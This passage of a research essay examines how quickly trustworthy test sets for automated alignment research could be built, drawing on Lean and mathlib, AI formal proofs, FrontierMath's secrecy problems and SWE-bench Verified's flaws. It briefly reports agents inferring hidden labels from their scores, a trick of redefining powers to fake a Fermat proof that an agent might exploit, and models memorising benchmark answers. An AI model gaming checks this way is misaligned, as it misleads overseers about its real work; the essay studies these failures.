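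Such a set should be much faster to build than the cancer project's, because most alignment experiments are code. SCORE's computational reproductions depended heavily on good records. Researchers could obtain the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They got at least approximately the same result for 91% of papers when they had both the original data and code, but for 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Developers can save all of an automated researcher's code, data and logs as it works, so nobody should have to request them later. They could start now at little cost. AI agents could then do much of the rerunning.

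The disputes over meaning will be harder to resolve. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently tested the same question on the same data for each of 100 papers. Only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same result as the original, and 74% led to the same conclusion. Alignment researchers may well disagree more, since they often dispute whether a test measures deception at all.

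Giving each result three separate labels would help: whether the numbers come out the same, whether the effect appears in other models, and whether the conclusion follows. AI can do most of the work for the first two. The third needs expert reviewers, and if they still disagree after discussion, the label should be "disputed". A checker's score on disputed results would show only which reviewers it agrees with.

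The cancer project's stages give a rough idea of the lead time. With the AI savings assumed earlier, and if preparing and running the experiments took four weeks instead of 102, each result would take about 64 weeks, including 41 for the two rounds of review. Much of the time in journal review is spent waiting for busy volunteers. If full-time reviewers took two weeks over each round, the total would fall to about 27 weeks, so hiring them would save more time at that point than faster AI could.

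On these assumptions, a team that started in January 2027 could have its first labelled results by July and a set of 60 well before March 2028, if it had enough reviewers from the beginning. Experiments that need long training runs or access to a company's unreleased models would take longer. A team in a hurry would be tempted to leave those out, as the psychologists left out studies that needed brain scanners. The set would then be of little use for measuring how well a checker handles such experiments.

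## Lean's mathlib and the AI proofs of 2026

Two rounds of review added 41 weeks to the average paper in the cancer project, but in mathematics a computer can do much of the reviewing. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Lean dates from 2013 and its main library of mathematics from 2017, so both were available years before AI could make much use of them.

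### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language, with every step explicit enough for a computer to check. Most of the program helps the writer. A small part called the kernel checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person, a search program or an AI can propose the steps. Since the kernel checks them all the same way, users need to trust only the kernel, not the author.

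Leonardo de Moura released Lean as open-source code in 2013. Several other proof assistants can check a proof's logic, but none is as widely used, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before the sign := is the statement. It takes any two propositions, p and q, and a proof h that both are true, and concludes that q and p are both true. The proof comes after the sign. The first half of h, written h.1, proves p, and the second half, h.2, proves q. The angle brackets combine them into a new pair in the opposite order.

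Lean determines from the theorem's statement that the pair must prove q first and then p. It checks that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, and accepts the proof. If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the first half would prove p instead of q, and Lean would reject the proof. Lean checks a research proof in the same way, but over a huge number of such steps.

### Building the library

Research proofs rely on a lot of earlier mathematics. To state the local smoothing conjecture, for example, one needs integrals, Fourier transforms and a way to measure the size of a function. Each of these rests on simpler definitions, so a library of formal mathematics has what Ord calls serial depth. The early layers have to exist before anyone can state the later results.

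Lean's shared library, mathlib, began at a 2017 conference in Cambridge, when Lean's developers moved most of the mathematics out of the core program. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that mathlib then contained groups, rings, topological spaces, the rational numbers and little else. The founders had no clear goal beyond giving people a place to experiment. But each successful project drew more mathematicians to the community's chatroom, and they started their own projects, which added to the library.

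*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) names 73 contributors to mathlib. By 2021 there were more than 200. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), an account by people who work on the library, reports that it had 1.9 million lines of code in August 2025. It was still smaller than the main libraries for two older proof assistants, Isabelle (4.8 million lines) and Mizar (3.7 million).

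People have reviewed every addition to mathlib since the start, because a computer can check the proofs but not whether a definition is general enough for others to build on or will slow the library down. In one case, a redesign of how Lean converts between kinds of object cut the work of compiling the whole library by 19%. Reviews also train future reviewers by teaching newcomers how to design formal mathematics.

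This makes review the bottleneck. In 2025 mathlib had about 30 maintainers, most of whom also had teaching, supervision or administrative duties. About 1,500 proposed changes were open, or about 50 for each maintainer. One change to the topology section had spent 75 days in review. To spread the load, the maintainers let experienced contributors give a first approval, and they wrote software that finds style errors and suggests reviewers.

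Upkeep has also taken a lot of work. Lean 4 could not run code from Lean 3, so from late 2022 volunteers spent ten months moving about a million lines to the new version. An automatic translator did part of the job. The volunteers left more than 5,000 notes where the translation was imperfect, and about 1,500 of those remained two years later. Lean itself now has a full-time staff. De Moura's *Lean* describes a nonprofit that he and Sebastian Ullrich launched in August 2023, with 20 engineers and philanthropic funding.

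### From eleven years to one day

Before mathlib existed, a large formal proof could take a decade. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) illustrates the conjecture with oranges, which cannot be packed more densely than in a greengrocer's pile. The journal's referees spent years on the proof and could not fully certify it. Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to verify it by computer, and his team finished in August 2014. They had to formalise much of the background geometry and analysis themselves.

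| Theorem | Who formalised it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Hales and colleagues | 11 years, to August 2014 |
| A theorem of Scholze and Clausen in condensed mathematics | Volunteers using mathlib | 19 months, to July 2022 |
| Marton's conjecture | Volunteers using mathlib | 3 weeks in late 2023 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, using mathlib | 11 days in August 2026 |
| Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI | 1 day in October 2026 |

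The theorems differ a lot in length and difficulty, and Hales's proof also relied on enormous computer calculations, so the table isn't a fair comparison. It does show that the time had already fallen to weeks in 2023, when people still did nearly all the writing, so AI can't explain that part of the fall. It probably came from the library, better tools and a community that knew how to use them.

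The best-documented AI case is Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2024 Buzzard began a community project to formalise a proof, with £1 million of public funding over five years. Claude formalised one between 7 and 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Many copies worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform that breaks a proof into a tree of smaller statements and tracks their dependencies. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the same agents had failed without the platform. The human guidance consisted of remarks such as "Push Mazur to be done soon." By November, Anthropic had cut the time to 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

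According to Anthropic's technical account, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, not counting mathlib, and is mostly machine-written. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, puts it at more than five times the size of mathlib. But Claude could start from mathlib's definitions, and it also needed other earlier human work. Its main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and four mathematicians had already formalised a result that covers the smaller odd primes, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

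Buzzard compiled the proof himself and found that it checks. Even with 96 processor cores, this took almost 20 times as long as compiling mathlib.

### The October proofs

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

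Later that month, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in n in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a subexponential algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

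AI did most of the checking as well. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, so shared blind spots are harmless when writing the proof. But the kernel doesn't check the comparison with the printed version, where two copies could misread the same sentence in the same way.

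The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did that comparison for OpenAI's version within a day of the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but for a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would not have learned about the weaker bound or the required input size.

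Formal checking has also settled doubts about an older human proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026 it had passed formal verification, according to Quanta Magazine.

Formal proofs of this kind can save reviewers a lot of reading. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the same model that found them wrote the Lean versions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking the translation means reading 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. This saves work only in checking correctness, and somebody still has to study the argument to learn why a result is true or what else follows from it. Anthropic's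 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

### Could someone have built the library late?

Mathlib grew by about 650 lines a day in its first eight years. Claude's Fermat proof grew by about 1.2 million lines a day, roughly 1,800 times as fast. At that rate, AI could write as many lines in under two days as mathlib contained in 2025. In November a startup, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof had taken tens of thousands of pages, and a huge algebraic geometry textbook. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the work. In the process, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

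Starting early with AI was no advantage here. In May, Meta published a formalisation of 26 mathematics textbooks that was full of errors. Teams that began a few months later, with better models, succeeded at harder tasks. The argument for waiting predicts this for work that AI can speed up almost completely.

But line counts exaggerate what AI has replaced. Anthropic says the Fermat code is not yet in a form suitable for mathlib, and part of it is generated boilerplate. Buzzard still plans to add the basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib, and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide.

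If nobody had already built mathlib, AI might not have been able to write it in August 2026. Before this year, mathlib was the largest public collection of Lean code, and today's models probably learned much of their Lean from it. Without it, they might have been much worse at writing formal proofs, at least until developers found another way to train them. Working on mathlib also taught people like Buzzard enough Lean to judge the AI's output within days. The training data and these skills were part of what made the early work worthwhile, though no one had planned for them.

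Some parts of a library also need more human checking than others. Claude's proof contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas, but nobody has to read them to believe the final theorem, because the kernel has checked that it follows. Nobody has to read the definitions that appear only inside the proof either, because the theorem would still hold if Claude had defined an intermediate object oddly. People only have to read the definitions in the final statement, which for Fermat's Last Theorem are whole numbers, addition and powers. An automatic comparison confirmed that Claude had proved the statement as it stands in mathlib.

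Results in more advanced fields use definitions that take an expert to judge. AI can draft those too, but people have to agree on them. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation reflects this by favouring problems that people can state mostly with existing mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of new ones.

Two newer projects are testing how little human review a library needs. In Tau Ceti, AI writes and maintains all the code, but people direct and review the plans. Lean Pool goes further, replacing mathlib's demanding human review with automatic style checks and AI judgement so that it can grow faster. It holds 129 projects and about 900,000 lines of code. If mathematicians build on these libraries as readily as on mathlib, even more of the work could have waited. Neither project has been running long enough to show whether they will.

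My best reading of this evidence would be wrong to put in terms of a single lead time.

 Proofs and lemmas now take days, while definitions that people rely on still take as long as it takes experts to agree on them.

### What the checker leaves to people

A proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. In a 2023 discussion on the Lean community's Zulip chat, Jireh Loreaux showed how easily this can happen by "proving" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Earlier in the code, he had redefined powers so that every power equals 1. The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the theorem holds trivially. The last line looks exactly like the real theorem, and a reader would have to find the redefinition in what could be hundreds of files.

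Loreaux was joking, but an AI agent required to produce a checked proof might find the same trick. Tools that compare the final statement with a trusted copy can catch it, as they did for Claude's proof, provided someone has already written that copy.

An announcement can also include results that Lean has not checked. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also argue that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but Lean did not check that result.

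Occasionally the checker itself has a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. Lean's developers have fixed it. Such bugs are less worrying than wrong statements, because people can recheck old proofs with the corrected version or an independently written checker.

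For alignment, the main obstacle is writing the statement at all. It can be done when a property has an exact definition. Engineers have used mathlib to verify SampCert, a framework for differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure M has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of outcomes S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. Everything in the formula is mathematics, so Lean can check a proof of it.

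Suppose someone tried to prove in Lean that a trained model is honest. The model is a mathematical function f, which Lean could represent exactly, so the claim might be that f(x) is honest for every input x in some set X. But X would have to include every situation the model might meet after deployment, and nobody can list those. Honesty is even harder to define, because it depends on what the model believes, and researchers have no agreed definition of a belief in terms of a network's weights. They could replace honesty with something measurable, such as a low dishonesty score from a judge model, but the theorem would then be about the judge's scores, and they would still face the informal question of whether those scores track honesty.

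Some alignment work has precisely defined parts that a proof assistant could check, including theorems about idealised agents and the security of the software around a model. Even for these parts, the statement to be proved must be chosen carefully. In Anthropic's April study, a team could have tried to prove that no agent had permission to read the file of correct labels. The proof might well have succeeded, but it would not have stopped the agents from working out the labels from their scores, as some did.

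## FrontierMath and keeping test problems secret

A test of a model's ability works only while its answers stay secret, unlike a proof that Lean accepts, which is valid even if the model copied it. Epoch AI tried to build a test with secret answers in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### How Epoch AI built the test

By 2024 the best models scored above 90% on the standard school and competition tests. Epoch AI ran a pilot with money from the investor Nat Friedman, then looked for a larger funder. OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Problem authors reportedly earned $300 to $1,000 a problem, so the whole set would cost $90,000 to $300,000, not counting staff and reviewers.

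More than 60 mathematicians worked on the test that Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced in *FrontierMath* (November 2024). Each problem had to be new and have an answer that a computer could check, often a large number or a symbolic expression. Reviewers looked for errors and ambiguities, and for shortcuts, because the chance of guessing correctly was meant to be below 1%. The set grew from 180 problems in late November to the full 300 by the end of February 2025, according to the version history in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

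Those 300 problems form three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to research an early doctoral student might do. By January 2025 OpenAI had also commissioned a harder fourth tier, for which professors and postdocs turned a few weeks of research in their own fields into a question with a checkable answer. They finished the set around Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, a two-day meeting in Berkeley in May. Epoch AI expected each participant to bring a prepared problem. The 50 problems were ready in July, so Tier 4 took about six months.

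| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 300 | 50 |
| Complete | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Best score at launch | Under 2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026 | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 87% | 88% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored the 6.3%, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. At the time, Epoch thought some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems still private (97.6%), and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

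### Errors that few people could see

Part of the jump between early 2026 and June came from repairs to the test. At launch, a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Later, OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit. According to henry, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by 11 May 2026 the AI review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

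The final count was higher, at 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released on 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. If each of those errors had made the grader reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models, but their rankings barely changed.

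Secrecy is probably part of why the errors lasted so long, because only a few authors, reviewers and staff ever read a secret problem, while thousands of people can complain about a faulty public one. The people best placed to notice the mistakes worked for the company whose models were being tested.

AI now makes such audits much quicker. The corrected release came about a month after the May notice, and that time included the human review. In separate work on nine popular benchmarks, researchers used statistics to find questions that unusually many models failed, then had a language model examine them. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed, and Epoch's first estimate is a reason not to assume there were few.

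### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the scores, but it can't share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, and it has admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

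Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to name the company publicly. It asked before FrontierMath launched in November 2024 and received consent shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding in its paper that day. It did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers until January, after contributors and other researchers had raised concerns.

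OpenAI had run the o3 test without Epoch's involvement. It had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Outsiders can't check such a promise. Even a company that keeps it could use the answers to choose between two versions of a model, which would be enough to inflate the score a little.

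Epoch offered a held-out portion of the problems as a safeguard. The Decoder reported that it already existed, but *bruce's shortform* pointed to a statement by the project's lead mathematician that it did not exist yet. Epoch was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose statements OpenAI would receive without the solutions. This offers limited protection, since a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems.

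Comparing a model's scores on the held-out problems with its scores on the rest can reveal signs of cheating. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a similar Tier 4 result for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others.

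So there is no evidence that OpenAI's models benefited, but the check is not very sensitive. With 53 solutions held back in Tiers 1–3, a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the rest, which could hide an advantage on the rest. Comparing the gap with that of a model from another company, without access to either set, would partly correct for this.

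### How a secret problem gets out

Every test of a closed model sends the problems to the company that runs it, and their secrecy then depends on what the company does with its logs. When GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out on its API, Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that they had earlier done the same with web apps from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

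Epoch has tried to limit the problems' exposure. When it tested Google's AI co-mathematician, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's workspaces during the test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports a score of 23 out of 48. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, Epoch used another host to keep the problems off the developer's servers. The connection to that host failed so often that Epoch could test only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

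ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs contests with visual puzzles, uses two hidden sets. For its 2025 puzzles, it tested commercial models over the internet on a "semi-private" set. It reserved a fully private set for contest entries, which ran on machines with no internet connection. Offline testing keeps the puzzles from leaking through company servers, but it requires developers to hand over their systems, which the leading companies don't do with their best models.

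People can leak problems too, usually without meaning to. Authors know the answers and may later publish the research behind them. Reviewers and colleagues at a symposium see other people's problems. Mathematicians who comment on models' attempts can also reveal information about a problem. In its post on GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI relayed one author's view that models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. His comment helps readers understand the score, but a developer could use it as a hint.

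Sometimes much of a problem's answer is already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. No custodian can prevent this kind of leak, though an AI search of the literature before a problem is added to the test might catch some cases.

### First Proof and secrets that last a few weeks

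The First Proof project uses each question only once, so it does not need to keep questions secret for years. Eleven mathematicians organised it around a meeting in early December 2025. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared in public. The group posted encrypted proofs, let anyone attempt the questions for about a week, and released the solutions on 13 February.

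The questions were partly exposed even during this short period of secrecy, because the team chose the ten by trying about 20 on Google's and OpenAI's models. They switched off data sharing for training, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept the text for three days and OpenAI for 30, or longer in some cases. The companies' servers therefore held the questions before publication, but not the answers.

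First Proof's first round was an informal experiment with no official grading. By June the project had a foundation to oversee it and a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes testing four systems on new questions for this benchmark. The best system solved six or seven out of ten (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In the third round, in October, the best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven (First Proof, 2026, *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark*).

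Most of the effort goes into human grading. For First Proof's October round, 30 expert reviewers met for two days to judge proofs from five systems. That is 60 reviewer-days for at most 50 solutions, or at least 1.2 days per solution. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten questions cost $36. FrontierMath's grader needs no reviewers because it only compares final answers, but it can't check how a model reached them. Models solved two of Jay Pantone's Tier 4 problems with valid numerical shortcuts that he had not intended. First Proof's reviewers also found that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

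Another way to avoid secrecy is to use questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero. There are initially no answers to leak, though a later solution can still end up in a model's training data. But the method works only where a computer can recognise a correct answer, which rules out most of the fuzzy tasks in alignment research. It also provides no known answers to score a reviewer against.

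### Problems written by AI

AI has helped find faults in test problems, but it failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which is a reason not to rely on it to write new problems. Varying an existing problem should be easier. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. AI could produce thousands of such variants, but most would test whether a model knows the same trick.

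A problem written by a model may also not be secret from that model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer has the text and the answer from the start. The model may also write much the same problem again for someone else, since the idea came from its training. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing essentially the same problem, and the developer has the model write k practice problems to train its successor. The chance that the secret problem is among them is

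1 − (1 − p)^k

If each practice problem has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a test problem, 100,000 practice problems give a 10% chance of at least one match, and a million give 63%. These inputs are illustrative, and the real chance per problem would be hard to measure because the same problem can be worded in different ways. Using models from other companies is a little safer, but they learn from much of the same text, so they may readily produce the same ideas.

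Keeping problems secret is more plausible when the answer depends on information that no model has. A team could run an open-weight model on its own computers, give it the details of an unpublished experiment, and ask it to draft questions. In alignment research, that information might be a flaw that people deliberately planted in a study. People would still have to verify the answers, and given the errors in FrontierMath, they should do so more than once.

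### The slow parts and the quick parts

Few people can write good test problems. Abouzaid and colleagues think a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year. At three a year each, 60 mathematicians would need 20 months to supply 300. Epoch was faster because it paid people to write problems instead of waiting for questions to come up in their research. Alignment has far fewer experts than mathematics, so writing even a commissioned set would take time from those experts' other work.

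A trusted custodian can apparently be ready within months. First Proof went from its planning meeting to a benchmark overseen by its own foundation in about six months. But its founders were well-known mathematicians, took no funding for the first round and had no ties to AI companies. An organisation without that standing would have to earn it. Even Epoch, already an established research group, lost some trust by agreeing to terms it could not disclose.

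Agreements with developers need to be in place before anyone writes a problem, because holding some problems back is much less convincing once the funder has seen them all. The agreements should cover who owns the problems, how long the developer keeps test queries and what the custodian may publish. More capable AI could draft the contract, but OpenAI took about six weeks just to let Epoch name it as the funder.

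The software is quick to build by comparison. FrontierMath's grader runs a short program submitted by the model and compares the result with the known answer. Today's coding agents could build something similar in days.

Test problems can be written too early. Tier 4 was saturated 14 months after launch. A set finished in December 2026 that lasted as long would be saturated by February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Problems in other subjects may last longer, because AI has progressed unusually fast in mathematics. Recruiting authors and settling the agreements could start now, and most of the writing could wait until the second half of 2027.

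## SWE-bench Verified and how tests built early go out of date

FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months, although its makers kept nearly all of it secret. SWE-bench Verified, a public test of whether AI can repair real software, lasted about 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after developers had checked every problem by hand, and stopped using it in February 2026. By then it had several faults, so its history helps show why tests lose value and how early is too early to build one.

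### How developers screened the problems

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turns old software repairs into test problems. Each problem gives the model an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a change, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model also gets the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change it to resolve the issue. A grader then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees: tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a successful repair, and tests that already passed and should still pass, to check that the change broke nothing else.

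Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular repair, so an equally good repair may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of an issue reporting that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model has to produce a warning message word for word, although the issue never mentions a warning.

To remove such problems, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. Its own engineers first labelled 50 problems carefully and used them to test applicants. Three developers then separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any problem that received even one rating of 2 or 3. This eliminated 68.3% of the problems and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500. The screening took roughly 5,100 reviews, or about 55 per developer.

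### From 33% to retirement

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems when SWE-bench Verified launched, about twice its score on the original SWE-bench. By August 2025 the best score was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

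OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the problem described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole test because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, but the 82 flawed problems mean that at least about 16% of the full test is flawed.

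These flaws had been in the benchmark since 2024, but they mattered more as models improved. GPT-4o failed about 334 problems, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model scoring 80.9% fails about 95, and the flawed problems could account for most of them.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's ID number. OpenAI did not publish the share of problems each model had seen, so it is unclear how much this affected scores.

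Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%, according to *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. It failed about 31 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have memorized the fixes or inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code, or some problems may have been less flawed than OpenAI thought.

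According to *SWE-bench*, a page of the same online summary, Anthropic had another Claude model look for copied code and distinctive comments and estimate the probability that each answer was memorised. The improvement over earlier models remained after Anthropic filtered out suspicious answers. But such a check could miss a model that has memorised only one useful fact, such as the name of a new setting, and writes the rest itself.

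In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI later had more reviewers check more problems, and found that at least 16% of the test's problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed", though it still gives the older estimate.

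### Why tests lose value

Saturation is the easiest problem to see coming. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. They compare the best score on a test, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much of the difference could be due to chance. An index near 1 means the test can hardly distinguish between the top models.

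The count of saturated tests depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. For a 500-question test on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 75%, their method gives an index of 0.85, which counts as highly saturated, while the usual standard error gives 0.03, which counts as low. Their ranking of the tests is much more stable, so their finding that larger tests saturate less is more useful than the count of 29.

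A test can also stop distinguishing between models at scores well below 100%, as SWE-bench Verified seemed to do at about 81%. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting scores into the length of task that a model completes half the time. By this method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% implied a jump from 6 hours to 34. The commenter had never published the method because nobody knew the highest achievable score, and without that number the estimates "could really be anything".

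Contamination can begin before anyone writes the test. SWE-bench's problems come from public code, which AI developers use to train models, and half the problems in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI warned at launch that models had probably seen some of them. A contaminated test can be worse than a saturated one because its scores still rise and look like progress.

When errors in a test are found late, people have to reconsider conclusions they have already drawn from it. MMLU, the test of college-level knowledge in Anthropic's August study, dates from 2020. In December 2026, two researchers in Colorado reported running 12 models on 5,406 of its questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the 69 disputed official answers were wrong. These errors affect only about 1% of the questions, but finding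 them took six years.

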